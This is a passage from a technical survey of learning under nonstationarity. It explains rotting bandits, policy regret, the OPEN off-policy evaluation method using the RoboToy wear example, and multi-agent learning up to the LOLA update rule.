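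Mistakes with rested arms also lose less reward than they seem to. If the gambler in the eight-round example pulls A six times and B twice, two of the pulls yield 0.6 and 0.5 from A instead of 0.65 each from B, so the regret is 1.3 − 1.1 = 0.2. B's good rewards are still available, and the gambler loses only by running out of rounds to collect them.

### One algorithm for both kinds of decay

Someone who runs a recommender may not know whether an item is losing clicks because it is old or because people have seen it too often. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) presents a method, RAW-UCB, that can be used without knowing the cause. It assumes only that no arm's average reward rises with time or with use.

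For each arm, the algorithm computes the average of the last pull, the last two pulls, the last three, and so on back to the beginning. To each average over h pulls it adds a margin for noise,

c(h) = √(2σ² log(2/δ) / h),

where σ measures the noise and δ is a small error probability that shrinks as the rounds go by. The smallest of these sums is the arm's score, and the algorithm pulls the arm with the highest score. When rewards only fall, the average over any run of recent pulls is at least as high as the next reward will be, apart from noise. Every sum is therefore a valid upper limit on the next reward, and the algorithm can safely use the lowest.

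Suppose, for simplicity, that the margin for a window of the last h pulls is 1/√h. An arm gave a reward of 0.9 on each of twelve pulls and then 0.4 on each of the next four. The average over all sixteen pulls is 0.775, so the limit is 0.775 + 0.25 = 1.025. The last pull alone gives a limit of 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, because the margin is wide for a single observation. The last four pulls give 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, the lowest limit of any window, so the algorithm uses a window of four pulls. After sixteen more pulls at 0.4, the best window covers all twenty pulls since the drop, and the limit is about 0.62. The algorithm finds these windows without being told that the reward dropped or when.

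RAW-UCB comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible worst-case regret for both decay from use and decay over time, including gradual drift and sudden drops. It requires the noise level as an input, but not the number of rounds, the variation budget or the cause of the decay. Seznec and colleagues tested it on click records for news articles on Yahoo's front page from May 2009, using the hours from 6 pm to 6 am, when clicks tended to fall. With a tuned margin, it beat a variant of Exp3 designed for changing rewards and did about as well as a method that restarts when it detects a change. The click records cover only decay over time, so decay from use was tested only in simulations.

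### Mixed decay and rising rewards

The guarantee holds when all the arms decay with use or when all decay with time. Seznec and colleagues prove that if one arm decays with use and another with time, any learner can have regret proportional to T, even without noise.

An eight-round example shows why. A restless arm pays 0.5 for four rounds and then nothing. A rested arm pays 1.0 per pull, either forever or for only four pulls before dropping to zero. If it drops, the best plan is to pull the restless arm for the first four rounds and the rested arm for the last four, which earns 2 + 4 = 6. Always pulling the better-paying arm earns only 4. If the rested arm never drops, each early pull of the restless arm loses 0.5. The learner cannot find out in time which case it faces, because the drop appears only after the fourth pull, when the restless arm has already stopped paying. The safest choice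 is to split the first four rounds evenly between the arms, which still gives a regret of 1 in either case. Extending the example to T rounds gives a regret of T/8, the figure in their proof.

RAW-UCB also depends on rewards never rising. If a restless arm falls to 0.2 and the learner leaves it, the arm may later climb to 0.9, but its score is still based on the old rewards, so the learner will rarely return to it. Algorithms for general drift therefore keep testing arms that look bad, or discard old data, which forces them to test those arms again. This testing adds regret even when nothing changes. Seznec and colleagues cite a theorem that if a learner has regret R on two arms that never change, then for long enough T there is a problem with only two change points on which its regret is at least T/(22R). A learner with very low regret in the unchanging problem rarely tries the worse arm,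 so that arm can become the better one for a long stretch without the learner detecting the change.

Rewards that rise with use are even harder to handle. For the first hundred pulls, a learner can't distinguish an arm that gives a reward of 0.1 for those pulls and 1.0 afterwards from an arm that always gives 0.1. Waiting doesn't help, because the reward changes only when the arm is pulled, and always pulling the arm with the highest current reward is no longer optimal. The assumption that rewards never rise also fails when boredom wears off, since a listener may enjoy a song again after a month without it.

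In both classical models, pulling one arm does not affect the others. The delivery robot's wheel wear fits neither model, because each hill trip also slows later trips on the flat road. *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (Genalti, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) represents such effects with a graph that specifies which pulls trigger a change in which arms. The arms are rested if each triggers only itself, and restless if every pull triggers every arm, because every arm is then triggered once per round. For wheel wear, a hill trip would trigger both roads and a flat-road trip would trigger neither. *Bellman-Centric Learning* (2026) also studies rewards that depend on past choices, in linear bandits with memory.

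### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

Other research makes no assumption about how rewards change. It attributes the changes to an *adversary*, who represents the worst case, and usually measures losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards. An *oblivious* adversary fixes the loss of each action in each round in advance. An *adaptive* adversary can also make the loss depend on the learner's earlier actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, write the loss in round t as fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ), where x₁ to xₜ are all the actions so far. If the adversary is oblivious, the loss in round t depends only on the current action, xₜ.

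The usual definition of regret compares the learner with a constant action y as follows, taking expected values and the y that makes the sum largest:

Ordinary regret = Σₜ [fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) − fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)]

The second term replaces the learner's current action with y but keeps its actual past actions. This is harmless if past actions don't affect losses. If they do, the term describes an impossible situation, in which the learner plays y in every round while the environment responds to the actions the learner actually took.

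Suppose a delivery robot can clean its camera each evening or skip cleaning. If it skips, its deliveries are late the next day, for a loss of 1, and if it cleans, the next day's loss is 0. A robot that starts with a clean camera and always skips loses 99 over 100 days. To compute its ordinary regret against cleaning, we keep each day's history fixed and change only that evening's choice, which cannot affect the day that has just ended. The comparison strategy therefore also loses 99, and the regret is zero.

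Arora and colleagues replace the comparison with the losses that y would really have led to:

Policy regret = Σₜ [fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − fₜ(y, …, y)]

A robot that had always cleaned its camera would have lost nothing, so the policy regret of always skipping is 99.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret ensures low ordinary regret. A pricing example shows that it does not. Two shops each set a high or a low price every week. Our shop earns 3 if both prices are high, 5 if only ours is low, and 1 if both are low. The rival starts high and then copies our price from the week before. Charging the high price for 100 weeks earns 300. Ordinary regret is 200, because in each week a low price would have earned 5 against the rival's high one. But always charging the low price would have earned only 104, with 5 in the first week and 1 in each of the other 99. A learner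 that minimises ordinary regret would move towards the low price.

### What a learner can guarantee

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary whose losses depend only on the learner's first action. If there are two actions, the learner picks one of them first with probability at least one half. The adversary sets every later loss to 1 if the learner started with that action, and to 0 if it started with the other. The learner's expected loss is therefore at least (T − 1)/2, whereas always playing the other action would have incurred no loss. The learner can't undo its first action, even if it works out what happened. Ordinary regret is zero here because later actions don't affect the losses.

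This is a worst case, and long memory alone does not make learning impossible. A rested arm's value depends on every pull since the first round, yet the algorithms for rotting arms do well because the decay has a simple form.

If losses depend only on the current action and the m actions before it, low policy regret is possible. Arora and colleagues take any ordinary bandit algorithm and make it repeat each chosen action for a batch of τ rounds, then report only the batch's average loss to the algorithm. The first m rounds of a batch may still reflect earlier choices. After that, the losses are those the learner would have had if it had always played this action. When τ is larger than m, policy regret is at most

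τ·R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

where R(J) is the original algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds. The first term is that regret, scaled up because each decision now lasts τ rounds. The second covers the m unreliable rounds in each of the T/τ batches, and the third an unfinished batch at the end. For Exp3, R(J) grows as √J, so the first term grows as √(Tτ). Setting τ near T^(1/3) balances it against the second, and both are then of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that means changing actions at most once every 100 rounds.

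Because τ must exceed m, the operator learns nothing from a two-week trial on the flat road if the other robots take three weeks to move away. Arora and colleagues did not know whether another method could improve on T^(2/3). Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, credit Dekel and colleagues with a 2014 proof that T^(2/3) is also a lower bound in a bandit setting.

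The basic guarantee compares the learner only with repeating a single action. In the eight-round example, the target would be 5.2, although switching once earns 6.0. Arora and colleagues extend the guarantee to comparisons with action sequences with a fixed number of switches. Levine and colleagues also use the term policy regret, but compare the learner with the best possible sequence of actions.

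### Opponents who respond to whole policies

Nguyen-Tang and Arora extend policy regret to *Markov games*, in which two players' actions both affect the environment's next state. The learner picks a policy for each episode, and the opponent's policy may depend on every policy the learner has used so far. In one example, a government sets tax rates and citizens respond by moving to places with lower taxes.

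How well a learner can do depends on how predictable its opponent is. If the opponent has unlimited memory, regret is proportional to T in the worst case. If its memory is limited but its way of responding can change between episodes, the number of episodes needed to learn may grow exponentially with episode length. Even an opponent that follows a fixed rule based only on the learner's current policy can defeat learning if it responds in unrelated ways to nearly identical policies, because the learner then has to try its policies one by one. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps per episode, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about a quadrillion.

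They therefore add a condition called *consistency*. If two of the learner's policies behave the same way in a given state at a given step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. In the example, the learner now has only 5 × 10 × 2 = 100 responses to learn, and its policy regret can grow as √T. For opponents who remember several episodes, the algorithm plays each exploratory policy for m − 1 episodes before collecting data. Mini-batching deals with lingering effects in much the same way.

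Opponents who pursue their own interests may not be consistent, although Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for them. The best reply in one state often depends on what the learner will do several steps later, as when a chess player heads for an endgame because the program plays endgames badly. If the program improved only its endgame, this player would change openings, which violates consistency. The algorithms tolerate small departures from the condition, but with extra regret in every episode. They also search through the learner's whole set of policies, so they show that the data would suffice but are not a practical way to compute the answer.

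*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends policy regret to games whose players see only part of the state. It still assumes that the opponent has limited memory and a fixed response rule, so the opponent's behaviour settles once the learner has played the same policy for m episodes in a row.

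## A robot that wears itself out

A gambler whose favourite arm decays with use can switch to an undamaged one. Chandak and colleagues built an example, RoboToy, in which using one option also makes the other worse. Each day a robot completes one task, either by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, which is faster and earns 10. Running also wears out the motors, which lowers all later returns from both walking and running by a small factor.

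Suppose each run costs 1%. After k runs, running brings 10 × 0.99ᵏ and walking brings 8 × 0.99ᵏ. Over n days, a robot that always runs earns

10 + 10 × 0.99 + … + 10 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ = 1,000 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

| Days | Always running | Always walking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96 | 80 |
| 25 | 222 | 200 |
| 48 | 383 | 384 |
| 100 | 634 | 800 |
| 200 | 866 | 1,600 |

The running robot's daily reward drops below 8 on day 24, but its early lead keeps its total ahead of the walking robot's until day 48. The running robot can never earn more than 1,000 in total, however long it works, while the walking robot earns that much by day 125.

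### Why tracking makes the wear worse

Wear lowers both rewards by the same proportion, so on any given day running brings 25% more than walking. A robot that uses a tracking method therefore runs every day, even after 99 runs, when running brings 3.70 and walking 2.96. A shorter memory or a quicker change detector would not help, because more accurate estimates of the two rewards would still favour running.

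The tracker has zero regret against a dynamic oracle, but its policy regret against always walking is 1,600 − 866 = 734.

Forecasting the trend as if it were exogenous fails here too, as it did when the delivery robot's designers added a clock to its state. After 100 days of running, the forecaster applies the 1% daily decline to both options and predicts that the robot would earn 232 from another 100 days of running or 186 from 100 days of walking. The prediction for running is right, but walking would earn 293.

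Running is sometimes the right choice. With new motors, a day of running earns 2 more than a day of walking but reduces everything the robot would earn afterwards by 1%, so running is better when those later earnings would be below 200. In a 200-day job, the best plan is to walk for 177 days and run for the last 23, which earns about 1,622. Wear reduces the gain and the loss from running by the same proportion, so it doesn't change when the robot should start running. To choose correctly, the agent has to know that running causes the wear and how many days remain.

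### Estimating how a policy would have done

Chandak and colleagues developed OPEN, an off-policy evaluation method that allows for this kind of wear. It uses records of past episodes and the probabilities that the logging policy gave to its actions to estimate the total return of another policy π over a number of future episodes. OPEN tracks a single number, Jᵢ(π), the return π could expect in the environment of episode i, instead of modeling the motors.

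The structure that Chandak and colleagues assume is *higher-order stationarity*, which means that the environment may change but the way it changes stays fixed. In their notation, if π has performance j in environment m, then for any policy π′ used in episode i,

Pr(Jᵢ₊₁(π) | Mᵢ = m; π′) = Pr(Jᵢ₊₁(π) | Jᵢ(π) = j; π′)

The left side depends on the whole hidden environment, while the right side depends only on how well π would currently do. The assumption therefore requires that π's current performance, together with the acting policy, be enough to predict π's next performance. RoboToy satisfies this because a run multiplies tomorrow's performance by 0.99 and a walk leaves it unchanged, regardless of the day.

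To illustrate the method, suppose the logging robot chose at random each day and ran 20% of the time. The operator wants to evaluate a policy that runs 80% of the time. With new motors, that policy's true performance is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6.

OPEN first estimates this performance for each past day by *importance weighting*. It multiplies the day's return by a weight ρ, the probability of the logged action under the new policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. A run gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a walk gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The estimate for a day with new motors is 4 × 10 = 40 if the robot ran and 0.25 × 8 = 2 if it walked. Neither is close to the correct value of 9.6, but their average under the logging policy is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 2 = 9.6.

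When an episode contains several decisions, the weight is the product of their ratios. The logging policy must also give some probability to every action the new policy might take. For example, logs from a robot that never ran contain no information about how running affects its motors.

### Weighting the change as well as the reward

The weighted estimates describe how the new policy would have done on each past day, but with motors worn by the logging robot. That robot ran on a fifth of the days, so performance in its logs falls by about 0.2% a day. Under the new policy, the robot would run on four fifths of the days and lose about 0.8% a day. After 200 days it would have 20% of its starting performance left, whereas extrapolating the logged trend gives 67%.

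OPEN corrects this with another weight. To learn how performance changes from day i to day i+1, it also multiplies the estimate for day i+1 by the weight for day i. Days on which the robot ran then count for more in the estimate of wear, just as they already do in the estimate of rewards. With new motors on day i, the expected result is

0.2 × 4 × (0.99 × 9.6) + 0.8 × 0.25 × 9.6 = 9.523

which is 0.992 × 9.6, the performance to expect after a day under the new policy. Chandak and colleagues prove the general result. Writing Ĵ for an estimated performance, ρᵢĴᵢ₊₁ has the same average as the performance π would have had in episode i+1 if π had also acted in episode i.

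### Noisy inputs and lagged performance

The remaining task is to estimate how each day's performance depends on the previous day's. In the example, the expected relation is Jᵢ₊₁ = θJᵢ with θ = 0.992. Least squares, which chooses the θ that minimizes the squared prediction errors, makes this relation look weaker than it is because its input is the noisy estimate Ĵᵢ. In the example, Ĵᵢ is either 2 or 40 when the true value is 9.6. These errors scatter the inputs widely without changing the true next-day performance. With enough data, errors in the quantity being predicted average out, but the bias from errors in the input remains.

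Chandak and colleagues give a formula for the result with unlimited data. If S is the average squared performance and N is the average variance of the errors in Ĵᵢ, least squares gives

θ × S / (S + N)

For new motors, S is about 92 and N is 231, so the formula gives 0.28 instead of 0.992. The derivation assumes that errors in the input and target are uncorrelated, but in this example the weight ρᵢ enters both. A direct calculation gives about 0.95. This error is smaller but still damaging, because it implies a loss of nearly 5% a day. After 50 days, the forecast would be 9% of the starting performance, compared with a true value of 67%.

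To remove the bias, OPEN uses an *instrumental variable*, a tool from economics and causal inference. An instrument is correlated with the true input but not with the errors in its measurement. OPEN can use the previous day's estimate, Ĵᵢ₋₁, as the instrument. Performance changes gradually, so yesterday's estimate is correlated with today's true performance. Today's error comes from whether the robot happens to run today, which yesterday's estimate does not help to predict. The two days are not independent, since a run yesterday wears the motors, but today's error still averages zero whatever happened yesterday.

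The regression has two stages. The method first learns to predict Ĵᵢ from Ĵᵢ₋₁, which filters out much of the noise, and then uses these predictions as inputs for estimating the next day's performance. When both relations are linear, the two stages reduce to one ratio:

θ̂ = Σ Ĵᵢ₋₁ ρᵢ Ĵᵢ₊₁ / Σ Ĵᵢ₋₁ Ĵᵢ

In the example, the numerator is on average 0.992 times the denominator, so the ratio settles on the right value.

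The large weights still make the estimate unstable. OPEN therefore leaves the observed returns unchanged, rescales the weights to add up to one, and applies them to the squared prediction errors. Chandak and colleagues prove that the estimate still converges to the true θ in the linear case. To forecast performance, OPEN applies the fitted relation to the latest performance, then to each successive result until it has covered all the future episodes.

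The version in their experiments predicts performance from several hundred past episodes instead of one (their appendix gives both 300 and 400), which allows for more complicated trends. Their convergence proof covers only a single past term. They found that Ĵᵢ₋₁ was too noisy to be a good instrument, so they used the observed return together with a more stable weighted estimate.

### Tests in four simulators

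In the main experiments, Chandak and colleagues applied each method to 2,000 episodes from a logging policy to predict another policy's return over the next 200 episodes. To find the true return, they copied the simulated environment as it stood after the logging period, ran the other policy in the copies, and averaged the returns from 30 possible futures. They varied the speed of change and ran 30 trials for every combination of method, environment and speed.

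For the toy robot, the logging policy mostly chose walking, and the policy under evaluation mostly chose running. In each of the other three environments, the policy under evaluation was close to optimal for a version of the environment that did not change, and the logging policy was an equal mix of that policy and random actions.

One of these was *mountain car*, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. After each episode, the engine lost power in proportion to the car's average speed, so the change was agent-induced. Another was a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which a controller sets a virtual patient's insulin doses over a day. Chandak and colleagues moved the patient's insulin sensitivity and other bodily parameters back and forth between two known settings. The doses had no effect on these changes, so they were exogenous.

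The last environment combined exogenous and agent-induced change. A dispatcher sends four air ambulances to emergencies in 34 zones of a conflict region and earns more for urgent cases. Sending an ambulance to a minor case may leave none for a serious one. The arrival rate of urgent cases rose and fell on its own, while each ambulance became slower the more often the dispatcher used it.

They compared OPEN with three other methods:

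- Weighted importance sampling corrects for the difference between the policies but treats all past episodes as if they came from one unchanging environment.
- The sliding-window version does the same with only the latest 400 episodes.
- Prognosticator, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, estimates the policy's performance in each past episode, fits a smooth curve over time, and extends it into the future. It assumes that the change is exogenous.

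Weighted importance sampling did well when nothing changed, but its bias grew as the change sped up. Prognosticator followed the trends better, but it was still clearly worse than OPEN when the agent caused some of the change. When change was fast, OPEN's estimates sometimes varied so much between trials that its mean squared error also rose.

Chandak and colleagues show the effect of the extra weight in one run on the toy robot. The running policy's performance declined slowly in the logs because the logging robot mostly walked. OPEN correctly predicted that it would decline faster once the running policy took over.

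More surprisingly, OPEN also beat Prognosticator when past actions had no effect on the change, both in the diabetes simulator and in a version of RoboToy whose rewards fluctuated on their own. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods forecast. Prognosticator builds its curve from waves of different frequencies. With too few waves it misses the trend, and with too many it fits the noise and forecasts poorly beyond the range of the data. OPEN predicts each performance from earlier ones, and its results depended less on how many it used than Prognosticator's did on the number of waves.

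If OPEN forecasts better even when the change is exogenous, some of its advantage in mountain car and ambulance dispatch may also come from better forecasting rather than from attributing wear to the right policy. Running OPEN with and without the extra weight in the same environments would separate the two effects, but Chandak and colleagues' sensitivity tests vary the number of past terms and the number of waves instead.

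The simulated wear was also gradual and followed a fixed rule, which suits the method. The diabetes simulator is a harder test because its equations are nonlinear. Nobody knows in advance what trend a policy's performance will follow, and OPEN's central assumption may hold only roughly.

### When the driver makes no difference

An operator who plans to keep the current policy doesn't need to know what drives the change. The policy being evaluated is then the one that produced the data, so every weight equals 1 and the extra weight has no effect. Suppose a robot has run on 80% of days and lost 0.8% of its performance a day. If it keeps running on 80% of days, it will keep losing 0.8% a day, whether the cause is running or rust that continues at the same rate.

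The cause of the decline matters when the operator considers a different policy, because running the robot less slows the decline only if running causes it. A forecast for the current policy is the same whether or not running is the cause, so it gives the operator no reason to change the policy.

An operator who knows the change is exogenous can also simplify the calculation. The returns still need weights because the two policies choose different actions, but the operator can omit the weight for the change between episodes, which makes the estimate less noisy.

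### Where the method breaks down

The weights are the main practical obstacle. In the robot's logs, only 4% of consecutive pairs of days contain two runs, but these pairs each have a weight of 4 × 4 = 16 and account for 64% of the total weight. The estimate of wear under the new policy therefore depends largely on about 80 pairs from 2,000 days of logs. If each day involved ten such choices instead of one, the weight for a single day could range from about one millionth to about one million. Logs from a policy similar to the new one would keep the weights moderate, but the operator would learn mainly about small changes in behaviour.

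A response lag makes this worse. OPEN needs only one extra weight because it assumes the next environment depends on actions from the latest episode alone. Chandak and colleagues note that the method needs further corrections if actions from several past episodes directly affect the next change. If other agents take three weeks to respond to a robot's daily behaviour, the correction might have to multiply together the weights from 21 days, which would leave hardly any usable data.

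The assumption about past performance can fail too. Chandak and colleagues describe an industrial motor that degrades for a long time while its performance stays level, then breaks down and drops to zero. No analysis of past returns could predict this failure, though a vibration sensor might. In other cases past returns contain the necessary information, but one episode is not enough. If performance rises and falls in a regular wave, the same value occurs on the way up and on the way down, so predicting the next value requires at least two past values. Chandak and colleagues therefore use more past terms in practice.

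They considered modelling the hidden cause, such as motor friction, instead. But logs often don't contain enough information to infer a hidden variable, and an operator who could infer it would still need to know how it affects the return. They therefore make their assumption directly about performance. This is convenient if the operator has only returns, but it leaves useful information unused if the operator also has a good wear sensor.

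OPEN also gives a single number without a confidence interval. Chandak and colleagues say that using it unmodified in safety-critical settings would be irresponsible. The methods they describe that did provide confidence intervals are not much better, because they assumed a stationary environment.

Finally, Chandak and colleagues left control, the problem of finding a good policy, to future work. An operator could use OPEN to score a few candidate policies and deploy the best, which would be enough to choose walking over running. But with thousands of candidates and noisy estimates, the top-scoring policy would probably be one whose estimate was too high by chance. The search would also miss the best plan for RoboToy, which switches from walking to running near the end, unless some candidates took into account the number of days left.

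### Later work on evaluation and control

Some recent work on forecasting a policy's value still treats change as exogenous. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) studies recommenders whose rewards depend on the date. It criticises Prognosticator for extrapolating from little more than the period's number, and uses past data from similar times instead. To predict a policy's value next December, for example, its method gives extra weight to records from earlier Decembers and fits a separate model to whatever the season doesn't explain. The method outperformed existing ones on synthetic data and on real recommendation data.

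This works for a road that ices over every winter, but not for motors that wear out. A robot's motors next December will be in a condition they have never been in before, and that condition will depend on how much the robot runs until then. In Shimizu and colleagues' formulation, the expected reward depends on the user, the time and the current action, but not on earlier actions.

Some robot controllers also adapt to wear without accounting for its cause. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) give each joint a health value between 0 and 1 and multiply the controller's commands by it, so a joint with a health of 0.5 carries out only half of each command. A neural network estimates these values from the last ten time steps, and the controller learns to shift effort to healthier joints. On flat ground, a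 simulated two-legged robot called Cassie had an average return of 52.1 with this controller, compared with 14.9 with one trained only on healthy joints and 16.9 with one trained on damaged joints without health estimates.

However, the simulator sets the health values independently of the robot's movements, and in the main tests they stay fixed for a whole episode. The controller therefore cannot learn that its own movements cause wear. On a real robot, shifting effort to the healthy joints might wear those out next. Zhang and colleagues show how much an agent can gain by tracking its own condition accurately, but not whether it can learn to preserve that condition.

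In *Prolonging Tool Life*, Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025) account for the damage an agent causes. Their robot arm pushes objects and opens doors with tools that can break. After each simulated episode, they use standard engineering formulas to calculate the stress at every point of the tool and add up the damage. If one episode uses up 1% of the life of the weakest point, the tool can survive another 99 like it. The agent gets a bonus for a longer remaining life, but only if it completed the task, since otherwise it could earn the bonus by doing nothing.

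In the object-pushing task, the expected life of four tools was 1.33 to 8.01 times as long as under a policy trained on the task alone, and the objects ended up about as close to the target. Minimising the twisting force on the arm was less reliable, because a gentle push can still concentrate stress at a weak spot. Wu and colleagues also ran the learned policies on a physical arm until the tools broke, and report that the tools lasted longer there too.

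Their approach avoids much of the difficulty that OPEN addresses, because the damage appears as a penalty in the reward and the agent doesn't have to discover it from declining returns. It requires a good model of the damage, which is available for a plastic tool but not for a patient or a customer. The designers also have to decide how much tool life is worth. In RoboToy, the right penalty for a run depends on the time left. With new motors and 100 days of walking ahead, a run reduces later rewards by 8, far more than the 2 it gains, but with 10 days ahead it reduces them by only 0.8.

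Other recent papers treat the environment as responding to the deployed policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies control when both dynamics and rewards depend on that policy, and Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, also allow for outside drift. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) examines whether a replacement policy is still an improvement in the environment its deployment produces. An operator who tested RoboToy's running against its walking for a single day would answer that question incorrectly.

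## Two learners that adapt to each other

RoboToy's motors wear by a fixed rule, which the robot could in principle learn. How another learning agent changes depends on its algorithm, rewards and past experience, and it may be building a model of our agent at the same time.

### What one player sees of a shared game

The standard model is a *Markov game*, which extends the Markov decision process to several agents that act at the same time. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a set of states, a transition function, a discount factor, and a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. With two agents, if ours takes action a and the other takes b in state s, the next state is s′ with probability p(s′|s, a, b) and our agent's reward is r₁(s, a, b).

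Our agent controls only a. If the other agent follows the policy π₂, it takes b with probability π₂(b|s), so the average reward for a is

r̄(s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b|s) r₁(s, a, b)

The dynamics average over b in the same way, as they did for the delivery robot on the flat road. When the other agent learns and its policy becomes π₂′, the reward for a changes by

Σ_b [π₂′(b|s) − π₂(b|s)] r₁(s, a, b)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the other agent moves a tenth of its probability from one action to another, the expected reward for each of our agent's actions changes by at most 0.1. Our agent therefore sees gradual drift in its rewards when the other agent learns slowly, and a change point when the other agent suddenly switches policy.

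Lin and colleagues point out that standard single-agent algorithms lose their guarantee of settling on a good policy when other agents are learning too.

### Where the other agent gets its data

Suppose the maker of a rival delivery robot trains it in a simulator and installs a new version every month. Our robot has no influence on these updates, so the change is exogenous. If the rival instead learns from the queues it encounters on the flat road, our robot's trips affect its training data, and the change is agent-induced. If the rival does both, the change is mixed.

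Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, write the other agent's learning rule as U₂(θ₂′|θ₂, τ), where θ₂ is the set of adjustable numbers that define its policy. The experience τ consists of a state, all agents' actions, the other agent's reward and the next state. The other agent's learning is exogenous if the probabilities of its future policies are the same whatever our agent does. An agent that learns from rewards in the same game will rarely meet this condition, because our agent's actions usually affect its rewards.

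One agent's influence shrinks as the number of agents grows. Khetarpal and colleagues suggest that most of the nonstationarity in human lives comes from a huge number of other agents who change their behaviour for reasons we may not know. A commuter who tries a new route barely affects the thousands of other drivers, so the commuter loses little by treating traffic as exogenous. A navigation app that directs a third of those drivers would lose much more by making the same assumption.

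### Five ways to deal with another learner

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts algorithms into five categories by how they deal with other agents. The last column gives the assumption each approach implies about the cause of the nonstationarity, which the survey doesn't use to sort them.

| Category | How our agent treats the other agent | Implied driver |
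|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Assumes that its policy stays the same | None |
| Forget | Gives recent data more weight | Exogenous |
| Respond to target opponents | Prepares for one type of opponent, such as one that always does the most harm | None or exogenous |
| Learn opponent models | Estimates its policy, or the policies it switches between, and plays the best reply | Usually exogenous |
| Theory of mind | Models it as an agent that reasons about ours | Agent-induced |

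The fourth category is less clear-cut than the others because a model of an opponent can include how it reacts to our agent, but many such models only predict what it will do next. Lin and colleagues describe two difficulties with these models. First, the opponent keeps learning while our agent observes it, so the data come from a mixture of its old and new policies. Second, the opponent may also be modelling our agent, so a complete model of the opponent would have to include its model of our agent, which would include our agent's model of the opponent, and so on without end.

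### Noticing that something has changed

An agent that forgets old data has to decide when to forget it. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) presents a detector that needs only a team's returns. It averages the returns of the last eight episodes, measures how much this average has been moving, and reports a change when recent values of that measure differ clearly from earlier ones.

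They tested it on two agents that share a reward. A speaker sees the colour of the goal and sends a message, and a listener sees several landmarks and has to move to the correct one. Halfway through 40,000 training episodes, the experimenters changed either the colours of the landmarks or the landmark that earned the reward.

After the reward changed, the full detector took an average of 251 episodes to raise an alarm. A simpler version without the middle step took only 104, but it had raised about 298 false alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change, or one every 67 episodes. It would probably have raised an alarm within the next hundred or so even if nothing had changed. The full detector had raised only about 11 false alarms, or one every 1,900 episodes, so its alarm is better evidence that it detected something. A third version that used the unprocessed returns detected the change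 in only one of three runs, more than 18,000 episodes late. The results were similar when the colours changed, also in three runs.

The experimenters made both changes to the task, so both were exogenous. A change in a teammate's policy would be harder to detect, because both agents' policies drift throughout training. We also can't tell from an alarm based on returns whether the cause was the task, the teammate or our agent's latest update.

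### Why independent learners end up defecting

Detecting the other agent's changes is not enough when our agent causes them. The usual example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. Cooperating instead of defecting therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

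If our agent cooperates with probability x and the other with probability y, our agent's expected reward is

V₁ = −2 − x + 2y

A *gradient learner* moves each parameter of its policy in the direction that raises its expected reward. The slope of V₁ with respect to x is −1 for every y, so our agent cooperates less after every update. The other agent does the same, and both end up with −2.

This is the same problem RoboToy had. If the other agent cooperates 90% of the time, our agent gets −0.2 by defecting and −1.2 by cooperating. If the other agent cooperates 10% of the time, our agent gets −1.8 by defecting and −2.8 by cooperating. Defecting is always better by 1, so our agent gains nothing by tracking y more accurately.

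In the *iterated* prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds. The well-known strategy *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) gave each agent five adjustable probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. These policies can express tit-for-tat, but independent gradient learners still averaged a reward of −1.98 per round, which corresponds to almost complete defection.

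### Learning through the opponent's update

Foerster and colleagues proposed a method called LOLA, which takes its name from the paper's title. They call the independent gradient learner *naive*. It updates its parameters θ₁ by

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

where δ is the step size and ∇₁ is the slope with respect to θ₁. A LOLA agent instead maximises the return it will get after the other agent's next update Δθ₂:

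V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

If the update is small, this is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner with step size η, so Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂). This update depends on θ₁, because our agent's policy affects which changes would benefit the other. Substituting it and taking the slope with respect to θ₁ gives the LOLA rule:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

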